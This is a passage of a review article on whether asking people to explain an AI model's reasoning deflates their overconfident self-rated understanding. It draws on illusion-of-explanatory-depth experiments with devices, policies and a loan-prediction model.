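# Asking people to explain an AI model's reasoning: does it correct overconfident understanding?

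## What users are asked to explain, and what this is meant to correct

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists have shown this with zippers and public policies, and some researchers now ask whether having people explain an AI model's reasoning would also correct their overconfidence about how well they understand it.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) put 147 people in roughly the position of a private lender on a website that matches lenders with borrowers. The site shows the lender a table of 16 loan requests, each with an AI model's estimate of the chance that the borrower will miss a payment. Red cells mark details that raised the estimate, blue cells mark details that lowered it, and stronger colours mean larger effects. When she hovers over one borrower's "3+ dependents", she reads that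 this lowered the risk by 7 percentage points, counting from 32%, the share of all requests in the data that ended in default. After sorting the table and looking at a few more rows, she may feel that she understands the model. The site then asks her to explain in 50 to 100 words how the model makes its predictions.

The coloured table is a *feature attribution*, a display that shows how much each input raised or lowered a model's prediction. The arithmetic is simple. Every score starts at 32% and the inputs' contributions are added to it, so if a bad credit record adds 40 points and the dependents subtract 7, the borrower's score is 65%. The model is much more complicated. It consists of 100 decision trees that vote, and the effect of one fact about a borrower can depend on the others, so having three dependents may lower the risk for one borrower and barely matter for the next. After reading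 a handful of correct sums, the lender still hasn't learned the rule that produced them, and she can study the table for a long time without realising this.

If the lender does overrate her understanding, she has fallen for the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to believe one can explain how something works in more depth than one can. Depth here means a *mechanistic explanation*, which gives the causal steps by which a thing works rather than what it is for or how to use it. Ordinary speech blurs these. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" That person wants instructions, not an account of short-range radio waves. Similarly, a lender who can sort the table and read the colours knows how to use the display, and may mistake this for knowing how the model works. *Illusions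 of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also overrate their understanding because they count as their own knowledge whatever they could quickly get from a search engine or an AI.

To study the illusion, researchers use *self-rated understanding*, a person's own rating of how well they understand something, usually from 1 to 7. Chromik and colleagues defined three of the levels for their loan model. At level 1, people think they can name the facts the model has access to and what it predicts. At level 4, they think they know which facts matter more than others. At level 7, they think they know how much each particular value counts and how values interact. *Deflation* is a fall in the rating after a person tries to explain or takes a test. The procedure goes back to experiments, recounted in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, in which people rated their understanding of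 zippers and can openers, wrote out how they work, and later rated themselves again.

### Three things a user can explain

There are at least three things a person could be asked to explain about an AI model, compared with only one obvious thing for a zipper. Studies that seem similar often differ in which one participants had to explain.

Users may be asked to explain the system in general. In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked students to describe how ChatGPT generates its responses, "going from the first step to the last", and to consider how it selects, verifies and words its information. The lender is asked for the same kind of explanation, because her 50 to 100 words have to say how the model treats loan requests overall. A question this broad has no natural stopping point. An account of ChatGPT could end at "it learned from a lot of text"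 or fill a textbook, and people who don't know what a full answer would include have trouble judging how much theirs leaves out.

A user can also explain a single output, such as why this borrower got 65%. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) comes close to this. After each task with an AI agent that edits spreadsheets, the researchers asked participants to "explain what the agent did and why". They then coded the answers for features such as whether they mentioned a step the agent took, gave a mechanistic reason for a change, or pointed out where the agent went wrong. A user can answer this "why" well without saying anything about what went on inside the language model that drives the agent. For example, they could say that the agent averaged a column because the task called for a mean.

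Finally, a user can explain the content of the model's answer. In *Overconfidence without Understanding*, 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions and later wrote their explanations; one group had first put the questions to a customised ChatGPT. Their task was to explain the subject matter, with the chatbot as the source. Studies of programmers who work with coding agents are similar, except that the content is code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) measured how well people understood a codebase that an agent had helped them write, and found the lowest comprehension among those who had simply copied the task's criteria into their prompts. (These users chose their own way of prompting, so the habit may be a sign of low effort as much as a cause of low comprehension.)

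The lending case shows why content needs to stay separate. If someone asks the lender why people with three or more dependents would default less often, she might answer that they have settled households and more to lose. This is a claim about borrowers, and it may be true of them but false of the model, which may have learned a chance pattern in the 614 loan records that the researchers took their data from.

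Much of the evidence on explaining and AI comes from people explaining subject matter, which limits what it can show about their understanding of the AI. A student who correctly explains photosynthesis after a chatbot lesson has shown an understanding of photosynthesis, and the result applies to understanding the chatbot only by analogy. The term *explanation prompt* is therefore best kept for asking users to explain how a model works or why it gave an output.

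Users often confuse the reasons a chatbot gives for its answer with an account of how it produced that answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT, which usually adds details to support its answers. Nine of the 16 read these details as a more or less accurate account of how ChatGPT had reached the answer, some because the details came as numbered steps and some because they came with sources. Three participants, all knowledgeable about language models, rejected the idea outright. A *faithful explanation* is a stated reason that matches what actually produced the model's output, and Kim and colleagues stress that even developers find faithfulness extremely hard to check. So a user who answers an explanation prompt by repeating the chatbot's own reasons may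 give a clear, confident explanation that is wrong about the model.

### Explaining, explaining back and taking a test

The lender's paragraph is a *self-explanation*, an explanation a person produces for themselves, with or without a prompt. If she writes that the model always favours people with dependents, no one tells her whether that is true, so any drop in her confidence has to come from her own sense that the writing went badly.

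In *teach-back*, also called explain-back, the user explains something to a person or a system that checks the explanation and corrects it. The lender, for example, would be told that her claim about dependents fails for some borrowers. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (2025) describes a reading tool in which users write their own comment on a passage. An AI assistant marks the comment with a green tick or a red cross, suggests improvements, and does not accept the comment until it is good enough. A version for AI models would have to check explanations against how the model really behaves, which is much harder than checking comments against a passage.

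People can also be tested on the model and given feedback, without having to explain anything. The usual test is *forward simulation*, in which a person predicts what the model will output for a new case. Chromik and colleagues used eight questions. In six, people saw a loan request without the model's score and chose among five ranges, from 0–20% to 81–100%. In the other two, they picked the riskiest or safest of three requests. Afterwards they saw the model's real scores next to their guesses, and how many of their eight answers had matched. Someone who then lowers their rating of their own understanding may be reacting to a bad result, which is sensible but tells us little about the effect of explaining. A study that uses both an explanation task and a test with feedback therefore needs a separate rating after each.

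Forward simulation also brings out the difference between local and global understanding. The lender has *local understanding* if she knows why the model gave one borrower 65%, and *global understanding* if she knows how it behaves across borrowers. She needs global understanding to predict the model's output for a request she has never seen. Feature attributions for single cases give her local understanding directly, but she has to work out the model's general behavior herself, row by row, and she may well get it wrong.

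In research on the illusion of explanatory depth, "self-explanation" means the user's own account, but papers on language models also use the term for an explanation the model writes. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) uses it in this second sense. Participants saw a yes/no question and a model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an altered version of the question, first without and then with the model's written reasoning. They also wrote short notes on how they had arrived at each guess, but the study compares predictions with and without the model's text, so it cannot show what effect writing the notes had. Only findings about users' own accounts bear on whether explaining corrects overconfidence.

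### What a correction would have to change

The value of building an explanation prompt into a product depends on whether it lowers users' ratings of their own understanding, whether they make better decisions afterwards, and how much time and effort the explanation takes. Lower ratings don't guarantee better decisions. The lender might admit that she has no idea how the model works and keep funding the applicants it recommends, perhaps reasonably, because she has nothing better to go on.

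Decisions need terms of their own. Suppose, for simplicity, that the site turns each score into advice to lend or not to lend.

- *Overreliance* is following wrong advice. The model clears a borrower, the lender funds the loan, and the borrower stops paying.
- *Underreliance* is rejecting right advice. The model clears a borrower who would have repaid, and the lender refuses because the number of dependents worries her.
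- *Appropriate reliance* is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. She funds the borrower who will repay and turns down the one who won't, although the model cleared both.

This standard is demanding, and it differs from trust. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and note that people can rely heavily on an accurate system without being able to tell its good advice from its bad. The loan model was right on 83% of the requests that the researchers held back to test it. A lender who always followed it would therefore be right about 83 times in 100 and would overrely on it the other 17 times. A prompt that only made her warier might help her avoid some of those 17 errors, but it would also lead her to reject some of the good advice. To be right more often than if she always followed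 the model, she would have to reject more wrong recommendations than correct ones.

The rating raises a similar problem. According to *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a belief that one understands something is neutral in itself, and becomes an illusion only when it diverges from one's actual understanding. A lower rating is thus an improvement only if the old one was too high and the fall stops in about the right place. Imagine that the lender rates herself 6 on the seven-point scale while her knowledge of the model deserves a 4. Three quite different things could happen to her:

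| Outcome | Her rating | What her knowledge deserves |
|---|---|---|
| A lower rating, no truer than before | 6 → 2 | 4 → 4 |
| A lower and truer rating | 6 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Better understanding, with no deflation | 6 → 6 | 4 → 6 |

In the top row, her rating is two points off before and two points off after, in the opposite direction. In the bottom row, she has learned something, so her unchanged rating is now accurate, but researchers who measured only whether ratings fell would record a failure. Researchers cannot observe the right-hand column directly, so they have to use a test in its place, and there is no established way to equate a 4 on the scale with four correct predictions out of eight. It is much easier to show that ratings fell, or that test scores rose, than to show that a rating became accurate.

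People's ratings of how well they understand an AI probably don't always match how well they understand it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding a language model's written explanations to charts of an AI's reasoning raised people's perceived understanding and perceived trust. Both measures were ratings, so the result doesn't show whether anyone understood the AI better. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites evidence that explanations exposing a model's inner workings improved measured understanding but barely changed self-ratings.

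*Better Together?* (2024) reports a similar mismatch. Explanations improved participants' understanding of an AI system, but their self-ratings did not rise to match. The researchers suggest that participants who saw the explanations noticed gaps they had not known about and closed some of them, then realised they could never look at every explanation on offer and rated themselves with that in mind. This interpretation is after the fact but plausible, and it means that people can learn even when their self-ratings stay flat or fall.

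## Experiments on everyday mechanisms

The method of rating, explaining and rating again comes from Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, two Yale psychologists who described the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people about zippers, can openers and other things whose workings anyone can look up. Many researchers have since replicated their finding that people rate their own understanding of a device lower after they try to explain it. The usual explanation is that people discover gaps in what they know about that particular device, but some newer experiments suggest that much of the drop is a general loss of confidence. If so, asking users to explain an AI model's reasoning might make them feel less sure without showing them what they have misunderstood.

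### The original procedure

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants to use the seven-point scale. The training showed, in words and pictures, what a person with an understanding of 1, 4 or 7 could explain about a crossbow. Without such training, participants could give the same rating to different levels of understanding. Wilson describes and reuses the training in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*.

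According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated their understanding of 48 items and wrote a step-by-step account of how four of them work. In the version of the instructions that Wilson reused, each step had to cause the next in one continuous chain, and participants had to "tell as complete a story as you can, with no gaps". They rated their understanding of each item again immediately after explaining it.

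After the second rating, participants answered a diagnostic question that they could get right only if they knew the mechanism. For a lock, it might be why the wrong key slides in but won't turn. They then read an expert's explanation and gave their final ratings. These later steps bring in outside information, so people who lower their rating at the end may be comparing themselves with the expert. At the second rating, their only new information is how well they managed to write their own explanation.

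Ratings usually fall only modestly. Wilson and Marsh (2023) ran a shorter version, which stops at the second rating, with about 50 people and five devices. Ratings fell reliably for four of the five. The falls ranged from 0.37 standard deviations for a can opener to 0.83 for a car's ignition system, with a zipper at 0.67. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In Wilson's later experiment with 12 household devices, the average rating fell from 4.12 to 3.40. So people start near the middle of the scale, claiming what the crossbow training presents as a middling explanation, and end less than a point lower.

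### Why recipes don't show the illusion

Rozenblit and Keil also asked people about facts such as national capitals, procedures such as cooking pasta, and stories such as the plots of movies. People's starting ratings were about as high as for devices, but they fell little or not at all afterwards. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) specifies that the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that the illusion is more than ordinary overconfidence, since people who overrate themselves in general should also overrate their knowledge of capitals.

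The causes they proposed fit this pattern. People may look at a device's visible parts and forget the hidden ones, or they may confuse knowing what it does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who make the second mistake answer an easier question in place of a hard one. A recipe leaves little room for either mistake, because its steps are all visible and someone who can follow it from memory knows how it goes.

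If these causes are right, explaining should lower ratings most when people use a thing easily, can't see how it works, and are asked to explain exactly that. The lender with the coloured table of loan requests would be a good candidate, since the table hides the decision trees behind its numbers. But if the prompt let her describe how to read the colours instead, she could answer well and would have no reason to lower her rating.

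People may also mistake what others know for their own knowledge when they can easily get it. Wilson describes a 2016 experiment in which Sloman and Rabb told participants about made-up phenomena. Participants claimed to understand a phenomenon better when they heard that scientists understood it and that the information was easy to get. On this account, explaining corrects overconfidence because people have to produce the explanation on their own. A user who can ask a chatbot for help while answering an explanation prompt might remain as confident as before.

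Alter, Oppenheimer and Zemla proposed in 2010 that the illusion also depends on how abstractly people think. Someone who thinks of a thing in general terms pictures less of its detail and so has fewer chances to notice that a detail is missing. Asking for concrete steps should therefore expose the illusion, while asking what the thing is for should not.

Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, tested this idea indirectly. Some psychologists hold that power makes people think more abstractly, so powerful people should show a larger illusion. In three studies with 607 people, the researchers either manipulated power or measured how powerful participants felt. Participants showed the illusion for devices. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion. This is only weak evidence against Alter,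 Oppenheimer and Zemla, because feeling powerful may not have made participants think much more abstractly.

### Explaining a zipper and doubting snow

If ratings fall because people discover gaps in their knowledge, then failing to explain a zipper should lower their rating for zippers but not for snow. The original procedure couldn't test this, because participants re-rated only the items they had explained. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, had people re-rate every item in three preregistered experiments.

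For the first experiment they recruited 240 people online. Each rated six devices, explained one of them, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell for the device they had explained, and they also fell for the other five. It didn't matter how alike the devices seemed. Participants judged a zipper to be more like a sewing machine than like a helicopter, but the falls didn't follow these judgements. (The question was about general resemblance, so similarity in how two devices work might still matter.)

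The second experiment used the same six devices and added a comparison group of 172 people who copied out a paragraph describing the furniture in a bedroom instead of explaining anything. Meyers and colleagues also addressed the possibility, which Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had examined, that people misread the first rating. People might take "understanding" loosely at first, realise only on seeing the explanation prompt that the researchers mean a full causal chain, and then give a lower rating because they are answering a stricter question. Everyone therefore read before both ratings that understanding meant being able to give such a chain, and ratings still fell.

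The new instructions may also have lowered people's first ratings, which averaged about 3.5 for the same devices, compared with 4.0 in the first experiment. The comparison is loose because the participants were different, but it suggests that telling people exactly what counts as understanding removes some of the inflation in their ratings before they explain anything.

In the third experiment, Meyers and colleagues kept the zipper and the speedometer but replaced the other devices with questions about how snow forms, how earthquakes occur, how legal immigration affects the US job market, and how trade with China affects the average US citizen. People who explained one of these again lowered their ratings of the others. The table shows the average drop in each experiment, in points on the seven-point scale.

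| Experiment by Meyers and colleagues | Item the person explained | Items the person did not explain | People who only copied a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | no such group |
| Six devices, clearer instructions | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Devices, nature and economics | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The last column shows that ratings fell in both copying groups, even though copying a description of a bedroom doesn't teach people anything about zippers. Perhaps people used the extra time to reconsider, or took the repeated question as a hint that their first answer had been too high. First answers on questionnaires of this kind also tend to be higher than later ones, even when nothing happens in between. Meyers and colleagues point out that ratings in earlier studies' comparison groups usually didn't fall, so re-rating may not always have this effect. But without a comparison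 group, researchers can't tell how much of a fall comes from explaining.

After subtracting the copying group's fall, the fall for the item people explained was only 0.17 of a point in the second experiment, a difference that barely reached statistical significance on a one-sided test, and 0.06 in the third. For items people had not explained, it was 0.25 and 0.27. These are averages over quite different items, and Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else works better. Even so, the results fit poorly with the view that people mainly discover gaps in their understanding of the item they are explaining.

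Participants might also have lowered all their ratings because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. Meyers and colleagues respond with a result from the third experiment. People who explained how a speedometer works then rated their understanding of it higher but lowered their ratings of everything else, and the same happened with snow. Someone trying to please the researchers would presumably have lowered every rating. The argument is reasonable, but the 119 participants were divided among six topics, so each of these patterns is based on about 20 people.

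Another weakness is that fewer people finished in the groups that had to explain, with 156 explainers against 172 copiers in the second experiment and 119 against 145 in the third. If those who left were less inclined to question themselves, the remaining explainers would lower their ratings more than the copiers even if explaining had no effect. Meyers and colleagues answer that the imbalance was worse in the third experiment, where the effects were smaller. This is some evidence against the dropout explanation, but the third experiment also used different topics, which could account for the smaller effects.

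Roeder and Nelson found a similar spread from one policy to another in an unpublished 2015 manuscript, which Meyers and colleagues learned of only after finishing their own work. After explaining how a national flat tax might work, people rated their understanding of merit pay for teachers lower than they had before. Roeder and Nelson had no control group that skipped the explanation, so the drop could have come from rating twice.

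### A specific effect and a general one

At least two explanations fit the spread. In what Meyers and colleagues call the linked illusions model, people hold many separate illusions, such as one about zippers and another about snow, and failing to explain one thing may make them doubt their understanding of the others. Alternatively, people may have no special illusion, only general overconfidence that any failed explanation reduces. Procedures help test between the two because general overconfidence should extend to making cookies, whereas an illusion about hidden mechanisms should not.

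The University of Waterloo thesis that followed, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (Meyers, 2024), reports six preregistered experiments and a reanalysis of existing data. People showed no illusion for common procedures, which agrees with the 2002 results and is evidence against general overconfidence. But they did show one for the plots of familiar movies, where Rozenblit and Keil had found little. So the illusion isn't limited to causal mechanisms. Procedures and plots may differ because people practice recalling the steps of a familiar procedure each time they carry it out, while few have ever had to retell a whole plot.

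When Meyers added common procedures to the design of the earlier experiments, people showed no illusion. This is surprising, because trying to explain a helicopter should show someone the gaps in what they know about helicopters, whatever else is on the list. Perhaps thinking about things they can do well restored people's general confidence or changed the standard they used for the whole scale. Roeder and Nelson's manuscript suggests otherwise, since explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of other things about as much as explaining something hard did. The effects in the third published experiment were also small to begin with, so they may have disappeared by chance. At the least, a fall in self-rated understanding can depend on what else people are rating.

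Meyers favours a model in which failing to explain something has two temporary effects. People recognise gaps in their knowledge of that thing, and they also feel less knowledgeable about most other things.

Much of the evidence for a specific effect comes from the quality of the explanations, which Meyers had ChatGPT code. The more people had overrated their understanding of an item, compared with how well they explained it, the more they lowered their ratings. This held only for explained items. A general loss of confidence would not explain this pattern.

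However, if people's first rating is the measure of how well they thought they understood, as seems likely, then that rating enters both sides of the comparison, and some correlation would appear even if explaining had no effect. For example, someone who accidentally ticks 6 instead of 5 will appear to have overrated her understanding, and will also appear to lower her rating by a point when she ticks 5 the next time.

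Wilson also asked people how complete each explanation felt, which makes these experiments a partly independent check. In the first, 69 psychology students at Lehigh University rated their understanding of 12 household devices. They then explained six of them in writing, rating each again straight after explaining it. Finally, they rated the other six again, one at a time. Meyers and colleagues had collected all their second ratings on one page, which Wilson criticises because it encourages people to compare the items.

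Students' ratings of their understanding fell more for the devices they hadn't explained than for those they had, by about 0.9 of a point compared with 0.5, based on the averages Wilson reports. Wilson takes this as a sign that people overgeneralise from their difficulties. That may be right, but the students always rated the unexplained devices last, after six attempts at explaining, when they may have been tired or thoroughly discouraged. The experiment also had no group that rated the devices twice without explaining any. Nobody tested what the students knew about the unexplained devices, so the lower ratings could be too low or could be closer to the truth.

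The quality of the explanations mattered here too. Students lowered their rating for a device less when they felt their explanation was more complete. Ten extra percentage points of felt completeness went with a fall about 0.4 points smaller. Ratings also fell less when research assistants counted more causal links (places where one part acts on another) in the explanation. For the unexplained devices, none of these measures reliably predicted the change. The two-effects model would predict this pattern, but 69 students are too few to rule out a weaker relationship for unexplained devices, and felt completeness came fairly close to predicting the fall for them.

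Wilson's larger second experiment partly replicated the result. How complete an explanation felt to its writer still predicted how far the writer's rating of understanding fell, but in the better-fitting analysis the number of causal links no longer did. So the "recognition of gaps" may depend more on the writer's impression than on what the explanation leaves out. A student who omits half of a toaster's mechanism without noticing has little reason to lower her rating.

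### Whether the correction lasts a week

A temporary correction would be of limited use to people who work with an AI model for months. Meyers and colleagues didn't measure how long the effect lasts but guessed that it is short-lived. Wilson measured it by bringing 133 students back to the laboratory 7 to 10 days after they had explained six devices. Wilson asked for their current understanding so that they wouldn't just repeat their earlier answers.

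The students' ratings of the explained devices had risen slightly but were still clearly below their starting level. Wilson concludes that most of the reassessment had lasted. When the students explained devices in the second session, their ratings of the ones they had seen the week before fell again, though by less than half a point.

It's unclear what lasted from the first session, though. At the start of the second session, the students rated their understanding at an average of 3.13 for devices they had explained the week before, 3.04 for devices they had only rated, and 2.91 for devices that were new to the study. These differences were not significant. If the students had remembered particular gaps, such as not knowing what makes a toaster stop, one would expect their ratings of the explained devices to differ from the rest. They seem to have come back with a lower opinion of their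 knowledge of household devices in general.

Or the students may have learned how to use the scale. Once they have written out a causal chain "with no gaps", they know what the researchers mean by understanding and may rate themselves more strictly, even on devices they weren't asked to explain, such as a vacuum cleaner. The new devices might also be harder to understand, which can't be checked because there are no ratings of them from the first session.

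Wilson argues that the lasting fall rules out regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to move towards the average when people are measured again. But it doesn't rule out that first ratings tend to be too high, in which case every later rating would be lower even if nobody had explained anything. A group that came back after a week without having explained anything would have shown whether this caused the fall.

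### Where a user would look next

The two effects would have different consequences for the lender. Suppose she tries to explain the loan model and finds that she can say why a bad credit record raises the estimated risk, but not why three dependents lower it for one borrower and barely matter for another. If she has recognised a specific gap, she should become less sure about dependents and stay about as sure about credit records. She would also know to compare several borrowers with three dependents, or to be careful with recommendations that depend on that detail.

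If she has only lost confidence in general, her doubts don't help her decide what to check. She becomes less sure even about credit records, which she was right about. She might check more of everything, or check nothing and reject more of the model's advice, both good and bad. A lower rating on the seven-point scale would not show whether her doubts were general or specific.

An experiment could easily test whether explaining a model shows people specific gaps in their understanding or whether explaining anything lowers their confidence. Some users would explain the model, others would explain a zipper, and a third group would copy a text. If the zipper group lowered its ratings of the model as much as the first group did, explaining the model would be no better than explaining something else at revealing what people don't know about it. The researchers could also ask for separate ratings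 of each part of the model and record which cases people open afterwards. Users who had recognised particular gaps should spend more of their time on the parts they had explained badly.

Experiments on household devices offer only a hint of what people do. In Wilson's second experiment, 22 of the 133 students said they had looked up at least one of the devices during the week between sessions, without being asked to. Wilson removed their ratings of those devices, since reading about a device gives people a good reason to rate their understanding of it differently. Comparing how many students looked up devices they had explained with how many looked up devices they had only rated would have been a small but direct test of whether explaining prompts people to look into the right gaps in their understanding.

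## Does lower confidence change what people think and do?

People who discover that they can't explain something might hold their opinions about it less firmly. Psychologists have tested this idea mainly with political policies, about which many people have strong opinions and little detailed knowledge. The first experiments supported the idea. In most later ones, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding but kept their opinions.

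### Explaining a policy instead of defending it

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) reports three online experiments with people in the United States. In the first, 198 people rated how well they understood six policies: sanctions on Iran, a higher retirement age, single-payer health care, cap-and-trade for carbon emissions, a national flat tax, and merit pay for teachers. Each person then explained two of the policies step by step. After each explanation, they rated their understanding of the policy again and gave their position on it, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour). The researchers measured extremity as the distance from the midpoint of 4, so answers of 1 and 7 both scored 3.

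Average understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45, a drop similar to those for household devices. Extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 among the 87 people who gave their positions both before and after explaining. They might have felt obliged to sound less sure after writing a poor explanation, so the other 111 people gave their positions only afterwards. Their average extremity was 1.19, also lower than the first group's starting point, though this difference only just reached statistical significance. The shifts are small. A fall of 0.13 would result if about one answer in eight moved one step towards the middle and the rest stayed the same.

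Fernbach and colleagues think that trying to explain a policy makes people uncertain about it, and that uncertain people take milder positions. They report that people whose ratings of their own understanding fell more were less certain of their positions and held less extreme ones. But the correlation between the fall in ratings and extremity was weak (−0.19), and the same pattern would appear if some people became more cautious over a long questionnaire.

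The second experiment tested whether people have to explain how a policy works or only have to think harder about it. After the researchers removed people who failed an attention check, there were 47 who had explained how policies work and 65 who had listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. A reason can rest on a value or a feeling, so someone can oppose a flat tax because it seems unfair to the poor without knowing what it would do to government revenue.

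Self-rated understanding fell more among the people who explained. It fell slightly among those who listed reasons, mostly because some of them couldn't think of any. Only the explainers became more moderate, and the difference between the groups was again barely significant. Some people who listed reasons gave ones that only evaluated the policy, and they became more extreme.

This contrast matters for how designers word an explanation prompt. If the website asks the lender why she agrees with the model's recommendation, she can answer that the borrower looks reliable or that the model is usually right. Listing such reasons might make her more committed to her decision. To help her find the gaps in her understanding, the website would need to ask her how the model arrived at 65%.

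In the third experiment, 92 people either explained a policy or listed reasons for their position on it, then received a bonus of 20 cents. They could donate it to a group that campaigned for or against the policy, keep it, or turn it down. Among people with the strongest initial positions, those who had listed reasons were more likely to donate than those who had explained the policy. Among people with the weakest positions, there was no reliable difference.

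Fernbach and colleagues conclude that explaining made people less likely to donate. But everyone in the experiment either explained or listed reasons, so it's also possible that listing reasons made people more likely to donate and explaining had no effect. They also don't describe any ratings of understanding in this experiment, so it's not clear that lower confidence affected the donations.

### Larger replications

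In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the donation experiment once, with 343. They preregistered all three studies, fixing their plans before collecting the data. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining a policy, but their positions didn't become less extreme, and they favoured their own political side as much as before.

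None of the key effects was statistically significant. Crawford and Ruscio found that only one was large enough for the original study, with its smaller sample, to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. They did replicate an older finding that people hold their beliefs more strongly after justifying them. This suggests that a group that lists reasons is not a neutral comparison, which makes the donation result harder to interpret.

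Counts of successful and failed replications can hide this split between ratings and opinions. FORRT's replication database records Crawford and Ruscio's paper as a failed replication of *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, although the fall in self-rated understanding replicated. The philosopher Levy makes the opposite mistake in *Too humble for words* (2023), which lists Voelkel and colleagues among several researchers who replicated the moderation of attitudes. Their study replicated the fall in self-rated understanding and then measured prejudice.

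The largest test found the opposite of the original result. *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024) reports three replications and extensions with 5,139 people in Hong Kong in the years after its political conflict. The policies were more controversial than those in the original experiments, and people who set out their understanding of a policy held more extreme positions. Perhaps people who write at length about a divisive issue end up arguing for their side, whatever the instructions ask for.

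*Extremism, knowledge, and overconfidence in the covid-19 restriction times* (Hatori and Bhandary, 2024) found no significant average change in either measure. In March 2021, 500 Japanese adults were asked to describe the advantages and disadvantages of staying at home to limit the spread of the virus. Ratings of how well they understood the effects of staying at home went from 4.94 to 4.77, while ratings for the symptoms of COVID-19 rose a little. Listing pros and cons is closer to giving reasons than to tracing causes, which may be why ratings fell so little. People whose ratings did fall also tended to become more moderate, but the study had no comparison group, so this correlation has the same weakness as the correlation in the original experiment.

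### Policies people judge by their consequences

Steven Sloman, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, replied to Crawford and Ruscio in a 2022 paper with Vives. As Levy describes it, they argue that explaining a policy can moderate an opinion only if the opinion depends on what the policy would achieve. Some opinions rest on loyalty to a party or on a *protected value*, one that people refuse to trade against other goods. People with such opinions can admit that they don't know how the policy works and still see no reason to change sides. Sloman and Vives add that policies tend to become matters of loyalty over time, so people may have judged the policies in the 2013 paper by their consequences at the time but not eight years later.

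They tested this with four policies. They expected people to judge two of them by their consequences, namely cancelling student debt and capping the price of prescription medicines. They expected people to rely on protected values for the other two, which were stricter background checks for gun buyers and stricter conditions for US citizenship. People's positions became less extreme only on student debt and medicine prices.

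Levy writes that self-rated understanding fell for all four policies, but the abstract of Sloman and Vives's paper reports a fall only for policies that people judge by their consequences. If Levy is right, people can lose confidence in their understanding of a gun law without changing their opinion of it. Explaining may instead have left opinions on guns and citizenship unchanged because it didn't lower people's confidence on those issues, if the abstract is right.

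Earlier results were less consistent. *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues*, a master's thesis by Yılmaz (2021), describes three studies that Yılmaz learned about from Sloman and could not find in any published report. In the first, understanding and the extremity of people's views both fell, but only for issues that people judge by consequences. In the second, understanding fell only for issues based on values. In the third, people became more extreme on issues they judge by consequences. Given these differing results, one successful experiment with four policies is modest support for the theory.

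Yılmaz tested a similar idea in Turkey in two studies with about 250 people each. A separate group of students had rated how much their opinions on various issues depended on their moral beliefs. Yılmaz chose four moral issues, such as a ban on abortion, and four where opinions depended less on moral beliefs, such as whether to change the clocks for daylight saving time. The table shows the average changes in the first study. Understanding is on the seven-point scale and extremity runs from 0 to 3, as in the original experiments. A minus sign means positions became more extreme.

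| Task and type of issue | Fall in self-rated understanding | Fall in extremity |
|---|---|---|
| Explained, moral | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Explained, less moral | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Listed reasons, moral | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| Listed reasons, less moral | 0.26 | −0.01 |

Yılmaz predicted that explaining would lower both measures more for the less moral issues than for the moral ones, but the two studies did not support this. However, the fall of 0.10 in the second row is nearly as large as the 0.13 that Fernbach and colleagues found. An effect of that size is easy to miss with 241 people, so the thesis does not rule out Sloman and Vives's theory. Still, positions moved little even where ratings of understanding fell by half a point.

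Yılmaz also checked the written answers and found that 40 of the 102 people asked to explain the four policies step by step gave no mechanism for any policy. If a company adds an explanation prompt to its product, many users will probably also answer an easier question instead of explaining a mechanism.

If Sloman and Vives are right, explaining the loan model might change the lender's opinion of it more easily than explaining a gun policy changes a voter's opinion on guns. She presumably judges the model by its consequences, since a bad recommendation costs her money, and she has no party loyalty to it. But none of these experiments tested opinions about a tool that people use for their own decisions.

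### Prejudice and persuasion

People who keep their opinions might still become more tolerant of those who disagree. In *I know that I know nothing*, Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo (2018) tested this in two preregistered experiments. People tend to be prejudiced against groups whose beliefs differ from their own, and the researchers expected this prejudice to weaken once people saw how little they understood about politics.

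In the main experiment, 492 people rated how far the beliefs of 30 social groups differed from their own. They picked the three policies that mattered most to them from a list of ten, and either explained how each policy works or listed reasons for their position on it. Then they rated how much they disliked each group, how immoral they thought it was, and how willing they were to spend time with its members.

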